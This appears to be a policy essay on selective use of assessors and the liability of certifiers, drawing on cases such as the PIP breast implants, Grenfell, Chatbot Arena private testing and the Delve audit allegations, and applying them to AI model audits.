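A company that knows the assessors' reputations can go straight to the most lenient one. If one of the five passes half of all unsafe products and the other four each pass one in eight, the average pass rate is still 0.2. But an unsafe product sent to the lenient assessor has a 50% chance of passing on a single application, about the same as three tries with average assessors.

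Hidden failures also change what a certificate is worth to its reader. Suppose that half of all products are unsafe, and that assessors wrongly fail 10% of the safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a product is unsafe, given what the reader sees, is:

P(result if unsafe) / [P(result if unsafe) + P(result if safe)]

The probability of one pass and two failures is 3 × 0.2 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> = 0.384 for an unsafe product and 3 × 0.9 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.027 for a safe one, so a product with these results is unsafe with probability 0.93.

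| What the reader sees | Chance that the product is unsafe |
|---|---|
| One pass, from the only assessor the company hired | 18% |
| One pass, from a company that hired three assessors and hid any failures | 33% |
| All three results: three passes | 1% |
| All three results: two passes and one failure | 28% |
| All three results: one pass and two failures | 93% |

A reader who sees a single certificate can't tell whether the company hired one assessor or hired three and hid two failures, so an honest company falls under the same suspicion as a dishonest one. If companies publish every engagement, three assessments can give much better reassurance than one, or a clear warning. The list must include engagements that ended before the assessor wrote a report, because otherwise a company that expects to fail can cancel the work to keep it off the list.

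### The fictitious hip implant

In 2012, reporters working for the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph tried to get European approval for a hip implant that did not exist. They modelled it on a metal-on-metal hip that its maker had recalled worldwide, and presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). Their dossier disclosed tests in which the hip produced potentially toxic levels of metal in the body, as Medindia noted.

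Notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic nevertheless gave provisional approval, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. One representative told the reporters that the body was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', and its fee depended on whether the implant passed. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* adds that the reporters posed as agents of a Chinese manufacturer and received advice on how to present foreign products as locally made. In *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, Cohen (2012) describes visiting an office block in Seoul as part of the search for a certifier.

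The implant had only provisional approval, not a certificate, and a full review might still have stopped it. The investigation also can't show how lenient notified bodies were on average, because the reporters asked many of them only for a quotation. But a manufacturer of a bad hip implant needs approval from only one of the 14 bodies, and the reporters could learn a lot about each body's attitude before making a binding application.

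### Competition among vehicle testers

Journalists choose the cases they pursue, so those cases may be unusual. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) looked for leniency across a whole market, using 28 million emissions tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 licensed facilities in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete by charging less, but they could compete by passing cars. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and most garages earned far more from repairs than from tests.

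Each additional rival garage within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only about 7% of cars failed, so one more nearby rival led a garage to pass roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect of a single rival is small, but the effect grew with each additional rival up to the sixth.

Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's model, age and mileage, because areas with many test facilities might have cleaner cars. They then checked whether competition explained the leniency. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when there were other facilities nearby. The effect was also weak for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched garages.

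A third check was based on a known way to cheat. A mechanic can erase the faults stored in a car's computer, but the car then has to be driven for a while before its self-checks are complete. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars, which made the older cars easier to pass dishonestly. Competition raised pass rates more for the older cars.

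No one retested the cars, so the evidence for leniency comes from patterns in the results. But the study's three checks make other explanations hard to believe, and the leniency persisted even though the state was actively policing it. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

New garages responded to competition with more leniency than established ones. That is worrying for Illinois, where compulsory audits from 2028 will create work for firms with no track record in AI. However, AI auditors can set their own prices. A new firm could win clients by charging less, which might reduce the temptation to be lenient or might just leave it less time for each audit.

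### Fire tests before Grenfell

The fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people in June 2017. The official Grenfell Tower Inquiry examined how manufacturers had tested and sold the tower's cladding and insulation. It had sworn testimony and the companies' internal documents, so it could establish what people knew and intended, which test statistics can't show.

Official guidance generally kept combustible plastic insulation off tall buildings, but Inside Housing describes a "backdoor route" through a large-scale fire test called BS 8414. In this test, a laboratory builds a section of complete outer wall, including the insulation and the panels that cover it, and lights a fire at the base. The result applies only to that wall, since insulation that passes behind a fire-resistant panel might fail behind one that burns.

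Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, used this route in 2014 for its RS5000 product. It had the product tested at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a leading British testing laboratory. The Independent reports the inquiry's finding that the test wall contained two sets of fire-resistant boards and that Celotex had tested it "with the complicity of BRE". The inquiry also found that BRE's report left out these boards. Builders who read the report could not have known that the wall that passed was different from the one described.

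Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation, relied on a test of a wall with cement-based panels to market its K15 boards for high-rise buildings in general, according to Global Insulation. The inquiry found that later tests of walls containing K15 went disastrously in 2007 and 2008, and that Kingspan kept selling it. The inquiry said the company had "knowingly created a false market in insulation" for tall buildings, the NZ Herald reported.

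Kingspan replies that it had no role in the refurbishment, that contractors used K15 there without its knowledge, and that the inquiry named the cladding as the main reason the fire spread. These points concern Kingspan's share of the blame for the fire but don't address the finding about how it used its test results.

According to the inquiry, Arconic, which made the cladding, was determined to exploit what it saw as weak regulation in some places, including the UK, a form of shopping between countries. Arconic denies misleading any certifier, customer or member of the public. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* says the inquiry also criticised the British Board of Agrément, a certifier, and Local Authority Building Control, which represents municipal building inspectors.

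The inquiry recommended that manufacturers give a regulator the full testing history of a product, including failures. That would have exposed Kingspan's later tests, but exposing the boards in Celotex's wall would also have required someone to check that the test report was complete.

### What the EU rules stop and what they miss

The single-application rule for gas boilers stops a manufacturer from applying to several notified bodies and keeping the first approval. A body that refuses a boiler must tell the others, so the manufacturer can't hide the refusal when applying elsewhere. Another body may still approve the boiler, since the first might have been wrong, but it has reason to examine it more closely.

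The Medical Device Regulation goes further by requiring a manufacturer to tell a new notified body about earlier refusals and any application it withdrew before a decision. A notified body must also tell the others when a manufacturer withdraws an application. Without these rules, a manufacturer that expected a refusal could withdraw and apply elsewhere with no refusal on its record. For high-risk systems that go to a notified body, the AI Act requires the provider to apply to only one body and the bodies to tell each other about refusals, but it has no equally explicit rule on withdrawn applications.

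All these rules apply only once a manufacturer has formally applied. Before then, it can ask ten notified bodies for quotations and discuss its product with each, much as the reporters with the fictitious hip did. It can also send specimens to several testing laboratories and put the best report in its technical file. The rules also allow it to go straight to a body with a reputation for leniency. When a body shares a refusal, it informs other notified bodies and the authorities, but not usually the buyer.

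The EU normally doesn't let a laboratory choose the accreditation body that assesses it. Legislators could have assigned notified bodies to manufacturers in a similar way, but they wanted manufacturers to be able to choose among bodies across the single market.

The American rules on AI audits are looser. The White House Accord doesn't stop a developer from interviewing several auditors and hiring the most accommodating one. In Illinois, if a developer cancels an audit halfway, there is no report to publish. These gaps don't show that any developer has used them, and confidential contracts would make such conduct hard for outsiders to discover.

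### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selective testing of AI models is better documented, at least on public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The organisers, LMArena, turn the votes into scores, so that the chance of model A beating model B is:

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(score of B − score of A)/400</sup>)

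A lead of 17 points therefore means that a model wins about 52% of its contests, and a lead of 100 points means 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies were testing many unreleased models on the Arena under false names, including 27 from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models and 10 from Google. The Arena published scores only for models that became public. A company could therefore test many variants and release the one that scored highest, without the other scores being published.

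Any score based on a limited number of votes is partly luck, so the highest of several scores tends to be too high. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four entries from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

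LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the identical copies' scores were within the normal margin of error. It adds that every company may test as many variants as capacity allows, under a policy that has been public since March 2024. LMArena estimates that testing 50 variants would raise the best score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would fade as new votes came in.

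A company that picks the highest of many scores is exploiting the margin of error, so citing that margin doesn't rebut the criticism. The reported margins, of about 20 points either way, imply a standard error near 10. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena is right that further votes on the released model would remove most of this excess. Its objection to the paper's simulated gains is also fair, since their size depended on how much variation the researchers assumed. The paper also gives conflicting figures for these gains, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another.

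If the variants really differ, a company can also find the one that best suits the Arena's voters, and more votes will not remove that variant's advantage there. LMArena considers this useful because it helps developers find their best model. But that model may be the best only at pleasing people in short conversations, and the public never learns how the other variants scored. The programmer Simon Willison criticised LMArena for failing to address those unpublished scores.

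Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and LMArena depends on trust in its rankings, so both sides have something at stake. Neither side disputes that the private testing happened. However, the researchers could not see the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so they established that the policy allowed Meta to release the highest scorer, but not that it did.

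### Choosing the version, the scope and the time

Meta entered a special version of one Llama 4 model in LMArena's ranking. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the version that people could download, which ranked far lower, and tightened its policy. The word "experimental" in the entry's name was a hint, but few readers of the ranking would have understood from it that they could not get the model at the top.

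A pre-release safety test can leave a similar gap between the model tested and the model released, even without deception. The assessor may test a version from several weeks before launch, and the developer may then retrain the model or change its filters. The report should therefore identify the exact version tested, as a boiler certificate identifies the approved design.

A narrow scope can mislead people just as effectively. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) describes the 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a building of garment factories in Bangladesh, which killed 1,134 workers. TÜV India had audited a factory there against a code of conduct that did not cover the building's structure. The audit may have been accurate on everything it covered. The code fixed that scope in advance, whereas an AI developer often negotiates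 the scope of its own assessment.

Desai warns of this in AI, describing a hypothetical evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. For instance, an assessor could test only in English whether a chatbot gives out bomb-making instructions. "No harmful answers found" would be true, but readers would learn little from it about the chatbot's safety in Arabic.

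Developers also control how much time an assessor has. METR warned in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time, and that more effort would probably have drawn out better performance. This doesn't show that OpenAI kept the test short to get a milder result, since the rush to release models before competitors is enough to explain the short test.

Whatever the reason, losing test time makes a finding of no successful attacks weaker evidence of safety. If a red team has time for only 60 failed attempts instead of 300, the upper limit it can put on the success rate rises from about 1% to about 5%. The team could truthfully report that no attack succeeded in both cases, so readers need to know the number of attempts and the hours worked.

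### The allegations against Delve

Sometimes a third company helps to choose the assessor. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, reached a valuation of $300 million selling software that prepares companies for audits such as SOC 2, in which an accountant examines a company's data security controls.

In March 2026 an anonymous former customer of Delve, writing with others as DeepDelver (2026) in *Delve*, accused the company of supplying invented evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them. The post alleged that over 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months had gone through two audit firms, which approved the reports without real checks. According to the post, Delve's staff had also assured a customer that no client had ever failed an audit. Corporate Compliance Insights reports another allegation, that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical.

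Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies this. It says that licensed, independent auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that customers may choose their own auditor, and that reports resemble one another because they follow the same standards. In the later *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik blamed a cyberattack and a smear campaign, and apologised for falling short of the company's own standard. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free new audits and stopping any automation that involved the auditors' work.

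The central accusation of fraud remains unproven. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, confirms that the start-up investor Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory, but reports the allegations without verifying them. In *System and Organization Controls*, the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, announced that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it did not name. Delve's own corrections show that it had concerns about some of its auditors, but not that the auditors had approved false reports.

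The arrangement deserves attention even if every accusation is false, because a vendor that promises customers a quick pass has a reason to recommend auditors who rarely object. Those auditors have a reason to keep the vendor happy, since it can send them hundreds of clients. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises customers to get written confirmation that the auditors designed and ran their own tests. The case concerns data security rather than the safety of AI models, but the two markets are moving closer. Desai reports that the accountants' body now offers SOC 2 examinations jointly with AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents, with new technical tests every quarter.

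### When more assessors make a product safer

A developer can still have good reason to hire several assessors. An unsafe product has a 49% chance of passing if any one of the three assessors can approve it, but only a 0.8% chance if all three must (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). Mistakes that the assessors share would raise that figure, so it helps to choose teams that work differently. If three independent teams each find half of a model's weaknesses, together they find about 88%.

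The case for using a variety of assessors and tests is stronger for AI models than for boilers. No single team is likely to be expert in biology, hacking and the manipulation of users, and human attackers have broken defences that automated attacks had little effect on. Copying the boiler regulation's strict rule of one assessor per model could lose these benefits.

Second opinions also protect companies from an assessor's mistakes. In the example above, one safe product in ten fails its first assessment, and its maker has good reason to try again. The public needs the first result to stay visible beside the second.

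Singh and colleagues propose this for Chatbot Arena. They want every score published permanently, including those of private variants, and a limit of perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena planned a milder change. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would label its score "provisional" until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

Full publication might also lead developers to invite fewer outsiders to look for faults in unfinished models, since every early failure could become news. A register of engagements could allow for this by leaving out tests of models that never reach the public. But once a developer cites an outside assessment as a reason to trust a released model, readers need to know how many other assessors examined that model and what they found.

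## Who pays when a certified product causes harm?

An assessor that approves a dangerous product may lose clients, but it pays for the damage only if the law lets victims claim from it. In the EU that depends mainly on national law, and French and German courts reached opposite results about the same certifier and the same breast implants. AI assessors risk less than that certifier did, because injured people have few legal ways to claim from them and many assessors could not pay a large claim anyway.

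### How PIP deceived its certifier

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world. EU law required approval from a notified body, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification group. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, sets out what TÜV had to assess. From 1997, TÜV approved and audited PIP's quality system for design, production and final inspection. From 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design file, which listed a medical gel from the American supplier NuSil. TÜV did not have to routinely test finished implants.

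PIP filled many of its implants with an industrial silicone that was much cheaper than the approved gel. French criminal investigators dated the switch to October 2002. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* reports that TÜV carried out eight assessments at the factory between 1998 and 2008. TÜV announced every visit in advance and never physically inspected an implant. Before each visit, PIP's staff switched production back to the approved gel and hid all traces of the industrial silicone.

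Accounts differ on how PIP disguised its gel purchases, a detail that later decided lawsuits. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP falsified invoices so that it appeared to have bought the expected amount of medical gel. According to the Cour de cassation, the criminal investigation found that PIP deleted its purchases of industrial gel from its computer records but left the NuSil records alone. Those records showed no purchases in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 of the implants.

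The French medical products agency received information about possible problems in 2009 and inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010. Its inspectors found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the approved file. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. French courts convicted its managers of fraud and sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. PIP had used the industrial gel at random, so a woman could find out which gel she had only by having her implants removed. The French health ministry recommended removal as a precaution, because the implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

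### Why the victims turned to TÜV

A manufacturer normally bears strict liability for a defective product, so it must pay for the harm even if it took every care. But strict liability was worth little against PIP, which was bankrupt, and its insurer, Allianz, had limited its cover to harm in French territory. Neumann's *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“* explains that the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that this limit did not breach the EU's ban on discrimination by nationality. A woman who had received her implants in Germany therefore could not use EU law to claim on the policy.

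Some victims sued surgeons, clinics or public health agencies, and others sued TÜV, which was solvent and had annual revenue in the billions. The reinsurer Gen Re also cites the manufacturer's inadequate insurance as a likely reason so many claims were brought against TÜV.

Strict product liability did not apply to TÜV because it had neither made nor sold the implants. The women also had no contract with TÜV, so their best remaining claim was negligence. A claimant in negligence must usually show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take that care and thereby caused her harm. The parties disputed all three points.

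### What suspicion requires of a notified body

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that unannounced visits, tests of the implants and a look at PIP's business records would have exposed the fraud. A district court dismissed the claim in 2013, partly because she had no proof that her own implants contained industrial silicone. An appeal court also ruled against her, holding that certification served to give the manufacturer market access and created no duty to patients.

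The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, asked the EU Court of Justice what medical device law required of notified bodies. In February 2017 the Court answered in *Schmitt* that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. The law allowed all three but left the choice largely to the notified body.

That discretion is limited by a duty, in Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's account of the judgment, to act "with all due diligence". If there is evidence that a device might break the rules, the notified body must take all the steps needed to decide whether the device can keep its certificate. TÜV could therefore rely on PIP's paperwork during an ordinary audit, but a serious gap in that paperwork could oblige it to make an unannounced visit or have an implant tested.

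The Court also held that the rules on notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, but it left each country's law to decide whether patients have a right to compensation. Winau, Kaiser and colleagues report in *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems* that many German scholars found this inconsistent, since a duty that protects patients does them little good if they can't enforce it.

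### Germany: a possible claim, but no payment

Schmitt finally lost in June 2017. The lower courts had found that TÜV had not breached its duties. The Bundesgerichtshof was bound by that finding, so it did not decide whether a careless notified body could owe patients money.

In *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), the Bundesgerichtshof considered a health insurer's claim that TÜV should repay about €50,000 for operations on 26 women. The insurer first relied on contract. German law sometimes extends a contract's protection to an outsider, for instance when a property owner commissions an expert report to show a buyer. The court refused to extend it here because PIP, the implant maker, had hired TÜV to gain access to the market, and there was no sign that patients, who could not even see that TÜV was involved, had chosen the implants because of its work.

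The court was more receptive to the negligence claim. It held that the rules on notified bodies protect individual patients, so a body that culpably breaks them can owe those patients compensation. It compared TÜV with the state authority that approves medicines, which can be liable for careless work, and reasoned that a private body that takes the place of such an authority should not escape liability altogether.

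The judges also reasoned that if only the manufacturer could sue, a notified body would risk a claim for being too strict but not for being too lax. But they did not accept that PIP's bankruptcy alone was a reason to make someone else pay. The insurer still had to prove that TÜV had done something wrong, and the judges sent the case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg to examine the facts.

No German claimant is known to have won. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour, with the last claim ending in 2023. Courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims, according to the company. Its statement cites the Bundesgerichtshof's 2017 ruling but omits the 2020 ruling, under which German law now allows such claims in principle.

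### France: the missing gel

French courts reversed course several times. In November 2013, a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay each claimant €3,000, according to a government reply to the Assemblée nationale. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned the ruling in July 2015, and hundreds of women had to pay the money back, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

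The Cour de cassation quashed the appeal ruling in October 2018. TÜV had said that its audits covered PIP's raw-material records. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that the court thought this called for further investigation, which might have revealed that PIP's purchases of NuSil gel bore no relation to the number of implants it sold.

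Three appeal courts then reached three different results within months of each other in 2021:

- In January the court in Versailles found that TÜV had done its job properly.
- In February the court in Aix-en-Provence, ruling on a separate group of cases, found TÜV liable. Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) records that it accepted the claims of 13,456 women and turned away 6,205 others whose documents did not show that they had the certified model. At the €3,000 each that DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports, the bill would be about €40 million.
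- In May the court in Paris also found TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation reviewed these rulings and upheld the finding of fault in the Aix case, relying mainly on the purchasing records. Auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department between November 2004 and February 2009, and had told investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit. A year with no gel purchases and some 20,000 new implants was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the switch, because PIP's staff hid the industrial gel only when they knew auditors were coming. Simply asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would also have shown that something was wrong.

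TÜV objected that such a comparison would have been difficult, because its auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials and allow for old stocks and cancelled orders. It added that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' until late 2009, so there was no other reason for suspicion. These objections are fair if an auditor missed a shortfall of 10% or 20%, but much weaker if the manufacturer bought none of its main ingredient for a year.

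The Cour de cassation nevertheless quashed the award of damages and sent that part of the case to the appeal court in Lyon. The Aix judges had held TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV could not have been expected to notice the anomaly until November 2004. On this reasoning, a woman who received an implant filled with industrial gel in 2003 may have no claim against TÜV, because even a careful audit in late 2004 would have come after her surgery.

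In two 2024 decisions cited in Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the Cour de cassation again accepted that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections or follow up on warning signs.

French and German law therefore differ less than the results suggest. Both now allow a patient to sue a negligent notified body, and both follow the EU Court's test. The courts disagreed about the facts. The French courts that ruled against TÜV saw a warning sign in the records, while the German courts did not find that TÜV had failed in its duties. French criminal courts had also found that PIP defrauded TÜV, but a fraud victim can still be negligent towards others.

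The French reasoning could let certifiers reduce their legal risk by examining less. TÜV's exposure grew because its auditors had opened the purchasing records. A certifier that never looked might argue that it had received no warning. The French courts partly closed this gap by treating the check on raw materials as a normal step in an audit. AI evaluation has no settled list of normal steps, so an evaluator who never asked to see a model's internal test results would find it easier to make the same argument.

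### Insurance and the new Product Liability Directive

EU law generally requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state assumes their liability. The AI Act extends this duty to notified bodies for high-risk AI systems, requiring "appropriate" cover but setting no minimum sum. The Medical Device Regulation goes further by requiring cover that matches the scale of the body's work and the risk of the devices it certifies. Insurance pays out only when the insured body is liable, so even a large policy would not have helped a claimant who lost in a German court.

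Fines are another possible sanction. Winau and colleagues found that the 2021 draft of the AI Act expressly made notified bodies liable to fines only for giving authorities false or incomplete information. The final Act also lets authorities fine a notified body up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking its main duties. These fines give the body a reason to be careful, but the money does not go to people harmed by a faulty system.

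The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive's list of everyone else who may have to pay includes component makers, importers and, in some circumstances, distributors, warehouse operators and online marketplaces. It does not include certifiers or testing laboratories.

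Victims of a future case like PIP would therefore still have to prove that the notified body was negligent under national law, which the directive leaves in place. The directive permits, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable company is insolvent.

The directive may still affect AI assessors in two ways. First, a security firm that tests models might also sell a filter to protect them. If the filter failed, the firm could be strictly liable as the maker of a defective component, although it would not be strictly liable for carelessly testing the same model. Second, the directive lets courts order a defendant to hand over relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. A developer might then have to disclose an assessor's confidential report, including any warnings the developer ignored.

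### When does extra testing pay for the assessor?

Suppose that an assessor has a 1% chance of missing a defect that would cause €1 billion of harm. An extra round of tests costs €2 million and halves that chance. On average the tests prevent €5 million of harm (0.005 × €1 billion), so they are well worth running from the public's point of view. Whether they are worth running for the assessor depends on how much it would have to pay if it missed the defect:

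saving for the assessor = 0.005 × the most it could have to pay

| What the assessor could have to pay | Saving from the extra tests | Worth €2 million to the assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| The full €1 billion | €5 million | Yes |
| At most €400 million | €2 million | It breaks even |
| At most €20 million, because it has no other assets or insurance | €100,000 | No |
| At most €10 million, under a legal cap | €50,000 | No |
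| At most €500,000, its fee for the job | €2,500 | No |

Here, a €10 million liability cap removes 99% of the assessor's financial reason to run the tests, even though a small firm might consider that sum severe. The cap would have to be 40 times higher before the tests paid for themselves. If the worst defect could cause only €8 million of harm, the same cap wouldn't weaken the incentive to test, because the assessor would still face the whole loss.

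The table also assumes that victims always win. If they recovered the full amount in only one case out of four, testing would save an assessor with unlimited liability €1.25 million, and skipping the tests would still be cheaper. Victims' chance of success would have to exceed 40% for testing to be worth the cost. Given TÜV's record outside France, a certifier in its position could reasonably have expected a much lower chance.

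The type of liability affects the price of an assessment. Under strict liability, the assessor would still owe an average of €5 million per job after running the extra tests, because it would pay even for defects that careful work had missed. It would need to charge at least €7 million to cover the tests and the risk. Under negligence, an assessor that ran every reasonable test would owe nothing, so it could charge for the tests alone. Both rules give assessors a reason to run the extra tests, but assessments would cost less under negligence, as long as courts can tell careful work from careless work.

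### Who could make an AI assessor pay?

The developer can sue its assessor under their contract, but commercial testing contracts often cap such claims at or near the fee. The cap does not normally bind an injured stranger who sues the assessor for negligence. To cover strangers' claims, the assessor can ask the developer for an indemnity, a promise to pay them in its place. An indemnity protects a small assessor, but it also removes the assessor's financial reason to test more. The indemnity is worthless if the developer has gone bankrupt, as PIP had.

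Assessors can also add disclaimers stating that a report covers only the listed tests, is meant only for the developer and gives no assurance that the model is safe. These would weaken a claim by a business that bought the model because of the report. They matter less to someone who never read the report, such as a hospital patient whose treatment stopped because an AI system hacked the hospital. That patient would have difficulty showing that the assessor owed them a duty of care.

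American law offers some precedent for suing a certifier. In 1969 a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval the shoes carried. She could claim for negligent misrepresentation, though not under strict liability. But she had seen and trusted the seal, and few victims of an AI failure could say the same of an assessor's report. Courts have been less willing to allow claims for purely financial losses. In 1992 California's supreme court largely barred investors from suing a company's accountants for ordinary negligence in an audit.

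In Germany, the 2020 ruling gives victims a starting point for claims against notified bodies under the AI Act. But Winau and colleagues caution that judges must examine the purpose of each law separately. The harms may also differ, since someone misidentified by a faulty face-recognition system may lose a job or be detained for a day without any injury to their health. The outside evaluators that developers use under the EU's Code of Practice would be even harder to sue, because the AI Act gives them no detailed duties like those the French courts found TÜV had breached.

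Causation may be the largest obstacle to holding an AI assessor liable. PIP could not legally have sold its implants in the EU without TÜV's certificate, so withdrawing the certificate would have protected later patients. But most AI assessors cannot stop a release. An assessor that missed a dangerous ability could argue that the developer would have released the model anyway, and a victim would struggle to prove otherwise.

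A victim who overcame all this might still recover little money. Many AI assessors are start-ups or donor-funded groups, whereas the Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk includes incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage. Insurance could cover only part of the shortfall. Insurers rely on most customers not making a claim in a given year, but a single flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of businesses at once. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies.

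Public penalties mostly fall on developers. The Illinois law sets no penalty for an auditor that signs a careless report, and the White House Accord sets no penalties at all. California will be able to remove an auditor from its register, which takes away future work but doesn't compensate anyone who was harmed.

### What SB 813 does to lawsuits

California's SB 813 could have made it much harder to sue an AI developer. The version that circulated in 2025 offered a safe harbour, which would have given developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage if their model held a certificate from an approved private body.

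Such a defence would have made a certificate far more valuable to developers, and so increased the reward for finding a lenient certifier. It could also have left victims with nobody to sue, because a certified developer would have been protected and a claim against the certifier would have met all the obstacles above.

The legislature dropped this protection. In the version described in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of 1 July 2026, an audit of a model to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that the model caused harm, and the enacted law kept that approach. A developer can point to a good audit as a sign of care, but the jury may still decide that the developer was not careful enough. The victim can use a critical audit report to show that the developer knew about a danger.

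Under another clause in the committee's version, nobody is liable "solely for failure to comply" with one of the new standards. A victim would still have to show that the conduct was unreasonable and caused harm. None of these provisions deals specifically with claims against auditors. The provision on audit evidence concerns lawsuits over the development, modification or use of an AI system, so ordinary Californian law still determines whether an injured person can sue the auditor.

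### Would liability improve reports or empty them?

Supporters of liability can point out that the assessor is often the only outsider who has seen the evidence. The threat of a lawsuit gives the assessor a reason to be careful, whatever the client wants. Liability also provides a second source of compensation when the developer cannot pay. Business groups accept part of this argument. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations asked for auditors who would be "subject to reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence.

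Opponents fear that only large firms could bear the risk. An accounting firm with billions in revenue can pay a claim that would shut down a ten-person red team. Unpaid evaluators are in an even harder position because they have no fees to cover the cost of insurance. Some might stop testing the most dangerous abilities, where a mistake would lead to the largest claims.

The assessors that stayed might write less useful reports. An assessor worried about lawsuits could list the prompts it tried and the answers it received without judging whether the safeguards are adequate. It could also include so many warnings that a regulator could no longer tell which ones mattered.

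There is little evidence that liability drove certifiers out of the market in large numbers. TÜV Rheinland remained in business after the French judgments, but it is a large group and one case proves little. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell after the PIP scandal, but governments were tightening oversight of them at the same time, which probably explains much more of the decline than lawsuits do. There is also little evidence that liability improved certification. European authorities were already pressing notified bodies to make unannounced visits in 2013, years before the highest courts had settled whether TÜV could be liable.

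Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, describes a similar dispute about the accountants and rating agencies that vouch for companies on financial markets. Some scholars would hold them liable only for negligence, because reputation and public oversight also discipline them. Others cite the conduct of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and want strict liability, with caps. Langenbucher concludes that strict liability does not suit AI assessors well and favours accreditation, independence rules and more openness about test methods.

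That conclusion seems right for red-teaming and for tests of new abilities. A competent team can miss an attack that someone else finds a month later, and strict liability would punish that team as heavily as one that never tried. A negligence standard is fairer in principle, but without agreed methods a judge would have to decide what a reasonable red team does. French judges disagreed for a decade about the far simpler question of whether an auditor should have noticed a year without gel purchases.

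Courts could handle narrower claims much sooner. A judge can tell from records whether an assessor ran the tests it reported, used the model version it named, disclosed its failed runs and followed up a clear warning in its own files. Liability for these failures would put little pressure on a careful small firm, and insurers could estimate the risk more easily. It would discourage the vaguest reports less than a general duty to find every danger would, because the assessor would answer for the accuracy of its report rather than the safety of the model.

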